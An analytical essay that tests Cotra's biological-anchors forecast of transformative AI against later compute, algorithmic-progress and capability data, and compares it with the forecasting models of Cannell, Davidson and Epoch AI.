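Nobody can check the date in Cotra's forecast yet, because TAI has not arrived. But AI has gained other abilities that brains have, and her method should give roughly the right amount of compute for those too. Checking this is a hindcast, a test in which the method has to predict something that has already happened without using the answer. In the comments on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Jacob Cannell claims that if you apply the main anchors to networks that match a primate's vision or the language areas of the human cortex, they predict compute requirements orders of magnitude above what developers used.

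### A monkey's visual cortex

Cannell never published the calculation, but his figures for brains and Cotra's formula are enough to do it. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, is a suitable network because Cotra's requirements are for the algorithms of 2020. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images, using each one 32 times. At Cannell's figure of about 10^11 FLOP per image, the training took roughly 10^21 FLOP. He ranks CLIP's vision between an owl monkey's and a person's.

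An owl monkey's brain has about 1% of the capacity of a human brain, and its visual cortex is about a tenth of that. If the human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, the monkey's visual cortex performs 10^12. Cotra's formula for a neural network anchor then gives:

- F, with the model ten times as large as the brain region: 10^13 FLOP per subjective second
- P: 3 × 10^11 parameters
- data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10^11)^0.8 ≈ 2.6 × 10^12
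- H: 1 second, because the model finds out immediately whether it matched an image correctly
- total: 10^13 × 1 × 2.6 × 10^12 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about 26,000 times what CLIP used, which seems to support Cannell. The medium and long horizons would make the error far larger, but using them here would be unfair because nothing in Cotra's report implies that recognising a picture requires weeks of experience.

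The lifetime anchor does much better. An owl monkey grows up in roughly 10^8 seconds, about ten times faster than a person. Its visual cortex performs 10^20 FLOP in that time, a tenth of what CLIP used. Cotra's extra factor of 1,000 raises the prediction to 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times too much. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* points out that Cotra gives this anchor very little weight. The anchor with the smallest weight therefore comes closest to the compute CLIP used, at least if CLIP sees as well as an owl monkey.

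### What counts as the same ability

The result depends almost entirely on that last condition. Here is the same formula, with a horizon of one second, for four views of what CLIP can do:

| CLIP's ability is equivalent to | Speed of that brain or region (FLOP per second) | Predicted training compute (FLOP) | Prediction divided by the 10^21 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| a honey bee's whole brain | 5 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^21 | 2 |
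| the part of the monkey's visual cortex that classifies objects | 10^11 | 4 × 10^23 | 400 |
| the monkey's whole visual cortex | 10^12 | 3 × 10^25 | 26,000 |
| the human visual cortex | 10^14 | 10^29 | 100 million |

The bee's speed is Cannell's count of 10^9 synapses multiplied by the number of FLOP per synapse in a human brain. The second row uses his estimate that classification takes up about a tenth of the neurons involved in vision. The last row is based on the assumption that the visual cortex is a tenth of the brain in people too.

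Cotra thought the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees. Her formula passes this test almost perfectly if she was right, but fails by four orders of magnitude or more if Cannell is right about CLIP. The training compute is the same in every row, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Some evidence supports Cannell's ranking. Neuroscientists have compared artificial networks with recordings from the cortex and found that the two represent similar features at similar stages of processing. Networks also overtook people on the ImageNet test around 2015. Later tests showed that those networks relied on brittle cues and made simple mistakes, but newer ones such as CLIP are more robust. One of Cotra's defenders conceded that vision was a good argument, because it's hard to deny that machine vision now works well, but wanted to see the calculation.

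Still, a visual cortex does more than recognise objects in photographs. The neural recordings show that the networks compute something similar, but they don't show that the networks are as capable. The second row is probably the fairest of the four, because it compares CLIP with the neurons that do the same job. There the formula is too high by a factor of a few hundred. Most of this error comes from Cotra's assumption that the model must be ten times as large as the brain. Without that assumption, the formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is six times too high.

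Language is harder to judge. Cannell puts the language areas at about a tenth of the brain, so the formula again gives 10^29 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If GPT-3 matched the language areas, the formula is too high by a factor of 300,000. Cannell admits that GPT-3 lacked long-term memory, coherence and general reasoning, but he attributes these abilities to other parts of the brain, such as the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. He may be right about the anatomy, but if every failure of a language model is attributed to some other region, hardly any evidence could show that the model falls short of the language areas.

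Neither example provides much evidence about horizon length, the input that can change Cotra's requirement the most, because both networks learn from immediate feedback. A failed hindcast on vision is a reason to lower the assumed model size or amount of data, but somebody who believes that TAI needs a horizon of months can accept that correction and still keep most of a very high compute requirement.

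### Cannell's own model

Cannell proposed replacing the anchors with a single quantity, which he calls *cumulative optimization power*. It is the total computation that a network performs in training or that a brain performs while it grows up:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations per cycle and T is the number of cycles. (P here has nothing to do with the number of parameters.) His hypothesis is that the best systems at any level of P have about the same ability, whether they are biological or artificial, as long as the architecture is flexible and the network is large enough for its data. He picked 17 examples, which he says he chose before calculating anything. These are some of them:

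| Brain or brain region | P (FLOP) | Artificial network | P (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| honey bee | 10^17 | AlexNet, image classifier | 5 × 10^17 |
| owl monkey's visual cortex | 10^21 | CLIP | 10^21 |
| cat | 2 × 10^21 | AlphaGo, Go program | 5 × 10^20 |
| raven | 2 × 10^22 | VPT, Minecraft player | 5 × 10^22 |
| human language areas | 10^24 | Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 |
| whole human brain | 10^25 | none when he wrote in 2022 | none |

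The human figure is ten times Cotra's unadjusted 10^24 because Cannell converted the brain's activity to 10^16 FLOP per second instead of 10^15. He then extended the trend in training compute. According to the model, AI should have become about as capable as honey bees between 2012 and 2016 and as ravens between 2016 and 2024, and should become as capable as people between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75% probability of AGI by 2032.

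This is close to Cotra's model with all the weight on the lifetime anchor and no factor of 1,000. It has fewer adjustable parts than hers. It also gives dates for several levels of ability instead of one, so people can in principle check it earlier, but they have to agree on when AI became as capable as a raven.

The Minecraft example shows how difficult that is. OpenAI trained VPT on about eight years of video of people playing, then improved it by rewarding success. Cannell first wrote that it played as well as expert humans. An organiser of a Minecraft AI competition objected, and Cannell changed the claim to say it could craft diamond tools. He still ranked it between a cat and a raven. The organiser thought it was well below a cat, partly because VPT might just have memorised the most common human strategies. Another reader pointed out that a patient trainer can teach a cat to obey commands,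 which VPT can't learn at all. Cannell replied that a cat with its brain wired into Minecraft would never make a diamond tool, whereas a network trained like VPT could probably learn to hunt in a cat simulator, though nobody has tried either.

Cannell's table also includes the computers that secured the Ethereum cryptocurrency between 2018 and 2022. They performed the equivalent of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, thousands of times the compute of a human lifetime, but learned nothing. Cannell accepts that compute therefore limits ability but does not guarantee it.

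The same qualification means that later models haven't refuted his forecast. GPT-4 passed the human level of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 with about 3 × 10^25, and Grok 4 used about 50 times the human level. He said in 2022 that many models would exceed the brain's compute without being AGI. Each one has only a small chance of also having the right architecture, data and objectives. But this means that his model, like Cotra's, is most at risk of being proved wrong in the 2030s. His comparisons are a good reason to give the lifetime anchor more than 5% of the weight, but not all of it.

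### How fast compute was supposed to grow

Growth in compute is easier to check than a network's ability. Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. She originally assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Grok 4, released that year, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Measured from GPT-3 in 2020, her forecast amounts to growth of about 4.2-fold a year, and the actual growth was about 4.4-fold a year.

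The forecast was more accurate than she could have expected, partly because two errors happened to cancel. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run in 2023 cost $61 million and that this cost grows 2.4-fold a year, which implies only about $350 million for 2025. Developers therefore probably spent about a third as much as she expected and got three or four times as much computation per dollar.

Her algorithmic forecast was much less accurate. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every three years, better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3.2 in five years. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year, they multiply it by 243. In that case, her forecast of effective compute for 2025 was too low by a factor of about 95. Almost all of that error comes from algorithms, and the rest comes from her slightly low forecast of physical compute.

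*What Happened With Bio Anchors* reports that effective compute was expected to grow 3.6-fold per year and was observed to grow 10.7-fold. It bases these figures on work by John Crox, who updated Davidson's takeoff model in 2025 with newer data. But Crox himself gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's original settings and about 12-fold for actual growth.

Alexander's 10.7 and Crox's 12 differ only slightly. Alexander multiplies 3.6-fold growth in physical compute by threefold growth in efficiency. Crox uses the low end of Epoch AI's finding that physical compute grew four- to fivefold. If you instead multiply Crox's figures for spending and hardware, you get between 3.4 and 4, which includes Alexander's 3.6. The gap probably comes from whether you count FLOP directly or multiply growth in spending by growth in hardware.

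The difference between 3.6 and 2.5 matters more, and Alexander's number is probably a slip. In his explanation of the table, 3.6 is the *observed* growth in physical compute, before algorithms. It would be a strange coincidence if it were also the expected growth in effective compute. It doesn't fit Cotra's assumptions either, which give about fivefold a year up to 2025, when she expected spending to catch up quickly, and 2.1- to 2.5-fold after that. Davidson's settings can be broken down in the same way:

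| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson's original settings | Observed, in Crox's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.5-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | slightly above 1 | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Physical compute | 1.7-fold | about 2-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| Algorithms | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | about 1.25-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.1- to 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | about 12-fold |

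Davidson's 1.9 is the product of three growth rates: the share of world output that goes to chips grows 19% a year, the share of chips used for the largest run grows 55%, and the economy grows 3%. His model caps the largest run's share of chips at 10%, which it reaches around 2029 under the original settings. After that, physical compute grows by only about 25% a year.

Alexander says that both forecasters came close on spending and hardware and "got killed on algorithmic progress". That is right for Cotra's first five years. But her growth rates for spending and hardware after 2025 are also far below the recent trend, and most of the progress to TAI in her model is still to come. Whether those rates prove wrong depends on how soon money, chips or power run short, so it is too early to judge them.

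The last column also mixes two kinds of evidence. Outsiders can estimate physical compute from chips and training time, but they must infer algorithmic progress from a statistical model. Careful estimates of that progress range from less than twofold a year to well above tenfold. If the true rate from 2020 to 2025 was 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, Cotra's figure for effective compute in 2025 was too low by a factor of about 16 instead of 95.

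### Where the algorithmic error came from

Alexander traces the mistake to Cotra's main source, the study by Hernandez and Brown. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, and measured progress is slower for easy targets than for hard ones such as frontier AI.

The choice of target explains part of the error. But the 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu, from which Epoch AI took its rate, also used image classifiers and found a considerably faster rate of 2.5-fold a year. So Cotra's number would have gone up a lot even if nobody had measured language models.

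Her decision to lower Hernandez and Brown's rate from 1.7-fold a year to roughly 1.3 accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3 on a logarithmic scale. The rest arises because their rate was already below 3. The rates in her other evidence were also below threefold, so even the fastest of them, used without adjustment, would have been too low. The time software needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on the same hardware had halved every 13 months, which is a 1.9-fold improvement a year. A colleague's summary of an older study of six fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

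This makes the error look less careless, but the forecast should still have used a wide range instead of a single number. The three sources gave halving times between 13 and 36 months, and none of them was about language models.

### What the corrections do to the date

Alexander writes that when Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030. People often repeat this as if faster growth had moved the date by itself. In fact, Crox made two changes. He raised the growth rates, and he also lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research. The changes have separate effects:

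| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| none | 2040 |
| faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| lower requirement | 2032 |
| both | late 2028 |

The lower requirement moves the date by eight years, and faster growth moves it by five or six. Together they move it by between eleven and twelve years, which is less than the sum because a given reduction in the requirement saves fewer years when compute grows faster.

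The 2030 date is roughly the mean of three scenarios that Crox worked out in a spreadsheet. The central scenario, in which growth slows somewhat as training runs get more expensive, gives 2027 or 2028. The aggressive one gives 2026. The conservative one, which assumes much slower growth and a gap of eight orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation, gives about 2035. Unlike the original model, the spreadsheet leaves out most of the effect of AI on research before full automation.

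So the growth rates in Crox's update are the only correction of a forecast against data. The lower requirement depends on a guess about how much AI research AI systems could do in 2024. Without the lower requirement, Davidson's date is still in the mid-2030s.

Alexander makes the stronger claim that correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's model very close to current expectations. We can check this with the rough version of her calculation given earlier. Her median corresponds to a requirement of about 2 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, multiplied by 243 for better algorithms, is 1.2 × 10^29 effective FLOP, which is still 6.2 orders of magnitude below that requirement.

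If physical compute then grows at Cotra's rate of 1.7-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, reaching the requirement takes about nine years, until 2034. If physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, it takes six years, until 2031. If algorithms improve only 2.1-fold a year from 2020 onward and physical compute grows at Cotra's rate, the date is 2037 or 2038. Alexander's claim therefore holds up reasonably well without any change to Cotra's anchors, though it relies on threefold annual algorithmic progress continuing for another decade.

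But "close" here means close to what people expect in 2026. Alexander says Crox's date of 2030 "matches the current vibes". Those expectations may be better informed than Cotra's were, but they are still forecasts, and many of the people who hold them have read the same models.

### Competing explanations of the error

Alexander thinks the structure of Cotra's model was sound but one parameter ruined the result. He argues that progress since 2020 has come from compute, that the scaling laws have mostly held, and that researchers have been able to measure the gains from better methods as a multiplier on compute. The one visible break was in 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering, but he considers it too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

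A reply on LessWrong rejects this and blames the method. Its example is a Fermi estimate, in which you multiply several rough guesses. With five guesses, each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of four or five, though the writer's own demonstration, estimating the number of car dealerships in the United States, was off by a factor of ten. This works only if you know each factor fairly well. Cotra didn't know how TAI would work, so in the writer's view her guesses had no connection to it, and averaging several of them doesn't fix that.

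The reply makes the same point about Alexander's remark that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Suppose an economist forecasts growth of 2.5%, but the bottom tenth of the forecast consists of the Second Coming and the top tenth of aliens sharing their technology. A prime minister who noticed this would start to doubt the 80% in the middle, and wouldn't be reassured that the extremes cancel. The writer thinks the nematodes in the evolution anchor should have made Cotra's readers doubt the rest of her forecast in the same way.

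This is a fair reason to distrust the anchors, but it doesn't explain the observed error, which was in Cotra's forecast of how fast algorithms would improve. The comparison with nematodes had no influence on that forecast. It came from the part of the model that most resembles ordinary trend extrapolation, and it started from published measurements. Events between 2020 and 2026 provide little evidence about whether 10^35 FLOP is a sensible requirement, because no training run has come close to using that much compute.

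The reply's argument about reasoning models is stronger. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last. The writer sees this as the sort of change Yudkowsky had warned about. A commenter disagreed, arguing that longer reasoning gave about two years of progress at almost no cost but soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long. Either way, Cotra's model can represent longer reasoning only as a jump in algorithmic efficiency.

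Alexander's own use of time horizons is also flawed, because METR's time horizon is the length of a task, while Cotra's horizon length concerns feedback during training. He says that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, since AI can already do tasks that take people hours. But a model trained mostly on predicting the next word can still write a program that would take a person an afternoon, which would be a point in favour of short horizons. Under the short-horizon anchor, about 10^31 FLOP of such training would be enough for TAI, and nobody has tried training with that much.

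### The dispute of December 2025

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy had promoted a median timeline of about 30 years at the expense of views he considered saner, and that this had influenced which research got funding. He asked people who had been there to prove him wrong.

One respondent, who had some inside knowledge, agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly described Open Philanthropy's view around 2020. But he thought that Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she had left out the effect of AI on AI research before TAI, and that Open Philanthropy had corrected this through Davidson's model. An engineer who worked on that model added that the basic argument was already in a spreadsheet by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Davidson writes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that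 modelling the work done by AI before AGI makes timelines shorter.

This explanation is more compatible with Alexander's than it seems. Alexander says that AI's contribution to research has barely begun to have effects, so it can't explain why effective compute grew faster than expected up to 2025. But it could still be a large part of why the remaining progress toward transformative AI takes less time than Cotra assumed. Alexander estimates that Davidson's change moves the median about ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043.

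In 2021, Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk until 2022, thought the defensible range for the probability of TAI by 2036 was 10 to 50%. He now puts it at more than 50% by about 2031. He accepts that the earlier forecast may have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he argues that the 2021 range was already high enough to justify urgent action, and that the organisation deliberately planned for AI within ten, five and three years. An organisation can make good decisions with a mediocre forecast, so this defence doesn't show that the forecast was accurate.

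It is hard to say whether the error was foreseeable, because critics at the time disagreed about its direction. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* projected slower hardware improvement than Cotra did, and therefore later dates. Hobbhahn argued for earlier dates, but he had two more years of data. Yudkowsky argued that either deep learning would succeed soon or, if it needed until the 2050s, researchers would find something better first. His argument supports earlier dates without requiring an estimate of algorithmic progress. He now says that people "can do better by saying 'I don't know'" than by publishing wrong numbers.

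Yudkowsky's critics reply that he did imply some numbers. In 2017, he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. Both were partly jokes. A commenter takes them to imply a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI that could kill everybody and run the economy by itself, and guesses that Cotra's median for the same thing would have been about 2056. The commenter would call Yudkowsky the better forecaster if such AI arrives before 2037, and Cotra if it arrives later. A wait from 2022 to 2037 would be about twice as long as Yudkowsky implied and a little less than half as long as Cotra did. The commenter gave about a 55% chance that such AI would arrive by 2037, so on this view the two are almost equally likely to prove the better forecaster.

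### How much the forecast can be scored

Cotra's date of 2050 was the median of a very wide distribution, though much of the argument treats it as her prediction. Her model put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 17%. One reader compares this with life expectancy, where an early death doesn't refute the actuaries' estimate. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live about 30 more years, and about 5% of such women died by the age of 67.

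A logarithmic score takes the whole distribution into account. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster who gave the event twice the probability that another did scores one *bit* higher.

Suppose a rival forecaster said in 2020 that there was a 10% chance of TAI by the end of 2026 and a 40% chance by 2036. Cotra's model gave a 5% chance by 2028, so it gave at least a 95% chance of no TAI by the end of 2026, while the rival gave 90%. Cotra's model is therefore ahead by log₂(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.08 bits. A reader who began by trusting the two equally should now give Cotra's model a 51% chance of being the better one. Six years without TAI are only very weak evidence for the later forecast.

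The score for 2036 will be more informative:

| Outcome by 2036 | Cotra's model | Rival | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI has arrived | 17% | 40% | rival, by 1.2 bits |
| TAI has not arrived | 83% | 60% | Cotra, by 0.5 bits |

Even if TAI arrives, a reader who initially trusted the two forecasts equally would become only about 70% confident in the rival. These figures assume that TAI arrives as soon as the compute for it becomes affordable. Using Cotra's personal probability of 15% by 2036 instead hardly changes the result.

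Her own views have since moved much further than any such score would require. She has given a somewhat weaker milestone than TAI a 25% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, about five times the probabilities her 2020 model gave for TAI by those dates. She changed her mind because of what she learned about AI in the meantime, most of which the 2020 model assigned no probabilities to.

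Growth rates could have filled this gap, since people can check them every year. But Cotra entered them as single numbers, and a logarithmic score needs a probability. Taken literally, a forecast of exactly 1.3-fold growth assigns zero probability to threefold growth, so its score is minus infinity. Judging her that way would be silly, because she said plainly that she was unsure, but she didn't express that uncertainty in a form that can be scored.

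Some forecasters gave ranges that can be compared with the outcome. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports the superforecasters' 90% interval for FLOP per dollar, which turned out to be too low. Epoch's 80% interval for algorithmic progress in computer vision includes the threefold rate that most people now use for language models.

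## Writing an explicit likelihood

Cotra changed many of her numbers in response to evidence, but she rarely wrote down how probable that evidence was under different compute requirements. A forecaster who does this gives readers a calculation they can redo with their own priors:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(data | R)

P(R) is the prior for the requirement, and P(data | R) is the likelihood. The symbol ∝ means you still have to divide the products by their sum, as the gardener did.

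The hard part is finding data that would have looked different if the compute requirement had been different. The absence of TAI so far is the easiest fact to use, but it rules out very little. AI's current abilities and its scores on many benchmarks are more informative, but using them requires further assumptions about how they relate to TAI.

### Counting failures

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person hears only how much effort has gone into AI and whether it has produced AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

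One possible answer uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen N days in a row. If every chance of sunrise from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the first day, the probability is (N + 1)/(N + 2). For 64 years without AGI, the same rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance in the 16 years up to 2036.

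But Laplace's rule also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a lower starting chance, 1 in N, which he calls the *first-trial probability*. As in the simple version of his model earlier, the yearly chance falls to 1 in (N + n) after n failures. He chooses N by looking at other technologies. For example, he lists 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers took a median of 75 years to achieve. He settles on a first-trial probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year, with 1 in 300 as his central value, and says that all his arguments for these numbers are fairly weak.

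A calendar year may not be the best unit of effort, so he also tries a version in which every 1% increase in the largest training run's compute counts as one attempt. He uses percentages because his uncertainty about the requirement spans many orders of magnitude. There are about 231 such attempts in each tenfold increase. To convert the yearly chance into a chance per attempt, he goes through research effort:

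- The central chance is 1 in 300 per year of ordinary research.
- Research effort typically grows 4.3% a year, so a year contains about four increases of 1%, and each has a chance of about 1 in 1,270.
- During the seven years covered by Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, total research effort roughly doubled while algorithmic efficiency doubled 5.5 times. He therefore treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute, which makes the chance about 1 in 6,300 for each 1% of compute.

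He starts counting at the compute that a dollar bought in 1956. GPT-3 used almost 18 orders of magnitude more, so about 4,100 attempts had failed by 2020. If compute becomes 100 times cheaper by 2036 and the largest run costs $100 million, there will be about 770 more attempts, and the probability that one of them succeeds is:

770 / (6,300 + 4,100 + 770) ≈ 7%

If the largest run costs $100 billion, it is 13%.

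Compute has grown much faster than the cheaper scenario assumed. In that scenario, a $100 million run in 2036 would have used about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 in 2025, so almost all the attempts the scenario allowed by 2036 have already failed. According to the formula, the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute produces AGI has fallen from 2.2% to 2.0% since GPT-3. Most people who have used both GPT-3 and Grok 4 would say it has risen. The formula can't reflect this because its only evidence is whether AGI has arrived. Davidson lists the lack of evidence about how close AI is to AGI among the framework's weaknesses.

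Another weakness is that the framework doesn't set a level of compute by which AGI will probably have arrived. After GPT-3, the central version of the compute rule gives a 72% probability that AGI needs more than 10^41 FLOP, the level of Cotra's evolution anchor, while Cotra gave this about 10%. Davidson also tried a version that uses biological quantities. It starts counting at 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized model for two weeks to find its bugs, and sets the first-trial probability so that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time compute reaches the amount used in either a human lifetime or evolution. Considering these hypotheses raised his central estimate for the compute rule from about 10% to 15%.

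His overall estimate of 8% by 2036 combines the rules for years, research effort and compute. Each rule has a starting weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to AGI being impossible. He chose the weights by intuition, and other choices he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

Some readers object that research isn't a series of separate attempts with the same unknown chance of success, and that it makes no sense to talk about a first trial. He answers that the attempts are a convenient way to write down a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and that other ways would give similar results with similar inputs. This defends the mathematics well, but in making the argument he concedes that the inputs largely determine the answer. He also says that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that the probability of building it by 2036 is low. Anybody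 who puts that probability below about 5% must have expected, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### An update on three requirements

A forecaster who already has several hypotheses about the requirement can apply the absence of TAI to each of them directly. Suppose that three hypotheses seem equally likely. Their median requirements are 10^27, 10^32 and 10^36 FLOP, and each is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The largest training run has reached 10^28 effective FLOP without producing TAI. If enough compute always produces TAI, the likelihood of each hypothesis is the share of its curve that lies above 10^28:

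| Median requirement | Prior | Likelihood of no TAI at 10^28 FLOP | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 33.3% | 30.9% | 0.103 | 14% |
| 10^32 FLOP | 33.3% | 97.7% | 0.326 | 43% |
| 10^36 FLOP | 33.3% | 99.997% | 0.333 | 44% |

The lowest hypothesis loses more than half its probability, and what remains of its curve lies above 10^28 FLOP. The update lowers the probability that 10^30 FLOP would be enough from 36% to 17%, which has a large effect on near-term forecasts.

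The other two hypotheses remain almost equally likely, although one requires 10,000 times as much compute as the other, because TAI was not expected yet under either. The absence of TAI would favour the highest hypothesis over the middle one by about two to one only once the largest run had reached 10^32 FLOP, the point at which TAI has an even chance of having arrived under the middle hypothesis. Reaching that point would take almost four years even if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

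The update also depends on the assumption that enough compute always produces TAI. If developers with enough compute still fail half the time because they lack the right data or design, the posterior probabilities are 25%, 37% and 38%, so the lowest hypothesis keeps much more of its probability. A forecaster who expects such obstacles should include them in the likelihood as well as adding a delay to the final date.

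### Learning from abilities AI already has

AI systems have matched some abilities of animals and people, and a forecaster can compare the compute this took with what an anchor predicts. This is Cannell's hindcast turned into a likelihood. For each ability, write x for the base-10 logarithm of the predicted training compute and y for the logarithm of the compute that developers used. A simple model is:

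y = x + δ + ε

The offset δ is the same for every ability, while the noise ε varies from one ability to the next. If the anchor always overestimates compute by a factor of 100, δ is −2.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Ability | Predicted (x) | Used (y) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 21 | −1 |
| B | 24 | 21.5 | −2.5 |
| C | 26 | 22 | −4 |

Suppose that the forecaster's prior for δ is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The best estimate of δ is then a weighted average of the prior's centre, 0, and the average difference, −2.5. Each weight is one divided by the variance, which makes 1/9 for the prior and 3/4 for the three abilities together:

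δ ≈ (3/4 × −2.5) / (3/4 + 1/9) ≈ −2.2

The standard deviation of δ falls from 3 to 1.1. If the anchor's original estimate of the TAI requirement was 10^35 FLOP, the corrected estimate is about 10^32.8. The uncertainty, including the noise for TAI itself, shrinks from 3.6 orders of magnitude to 2.3. The correction makes the forecast date about two years earlier if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and about five and a half years earlier if it grows 2.5-fold.

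This works only if the anchor makes the same kind of error for TAI as for the abilities AI already has. Cotra's assumption that a model must be ten times as large as the brain would cause a shared error because it raises the prediction for every ability, but her long training horizons would not, since they apply to TAI and not to vision. The forecaster can allow for errors specific to TAI by adding an offset that applies only to it. If the offset has a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude, the total uncertainty shrinks only from 4.7 orders of magnitude to 3.8, and no data on image recognition can reduce it much further.

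The shared offset might not be constant either. In the table, the error grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude in the prediction, and a straight line fits the three points exactly. If we extend this line to a prediction of 10^35, the requirement is about 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the training compute of GPT-4. If that were right, TAI would already have arrived. The data on abilities can't rule out the line, so the likelihood should still include the fact that TAI has not arrived.

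A forecaster should also include abilities that AI has not matched. Otherwise the data will mostly contain abilities that turned out to need little compute, and the estimate of δ will be too low. For example, if the anchor predicts that some further ability takes 10^27 FLOP, AI might still lack it at 10^28. With the noise above, that result is five or six times as probable if δ is 0 as if δ is −2.2, so it pushes the estimate back up.

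The size of the noise depends partly on how sure we are that AI has matched an ability. In the comparison of CLIP with animal vision, the formula's prediction was anywhere from 2 times to 100 million times too high, depending on which brain or region CLIP was assumed to match. A noise standard deviation of 4 might therefore be more realistic than 2. The estimate of δ would then be −1.6 (with a standard deviation of 1.8) instead of −2.2.

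### Capability as a hidden quantity

Benchmarks avoid having to decide whether a Minecraft program is as clever as a cat. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues built the capability scale behind their estimate of algorithmic progress with a method similar to the one educational testers use to compare students who have taken different exams. They treat a model's capability C as a hidden number and predict its score on a benchmark of difficulty D as:

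score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here α is the benchmark's slope. A steep slope means scores rise quickly when a model's capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. In Epoch AI's current fit, the ARC-AGI puzzles and the machine-learning test WeirdML are equally difficult, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. The predictions stay the same if you add ten to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve all the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. This is only a choice of units, like setting zero degrees Celsius at the freezing point of water.

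The fit uses least squares with a small penalty on large values. This can be read as a likelihood with normal errors of the same variance for every score, combined with a weak prior. But the method gives only a single best estimate for each capability. The error bars show how far that estimate has to move before the fit gets 5% worse, so they don't represent probabilities.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry that moved the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the same research, to a Bayesian model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the full likelihood. The equation for the predicted score μ is the same, but the observed score varies around it according to a beta distribution, a type of curve that stays between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is:

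2 × σ × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Each benchmark has its own noise level σ. If σ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for a model that should score 50%, 6 points for one that should score 90%, and 2 points for one that should score 99%.

The priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range. The model uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes and noise levels usually vary, which helps with benchmarks that have few scores. After fitting, Epoch AI rescales the estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. These two values are therefore fixed, and the intervals for other models show uncertainty relative to them. OpenAI's o1, for example, has an ECI of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7.

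An explicit likelihood for AI capability exists, with published priors. But it uses only benchmark scores, not compute or release dates, so it doesn't forecast anything. Ho and colleagues made a forecast by extending the trend in their own scores. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, which would bring it to about 4.4 units in October 2028. They converted this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

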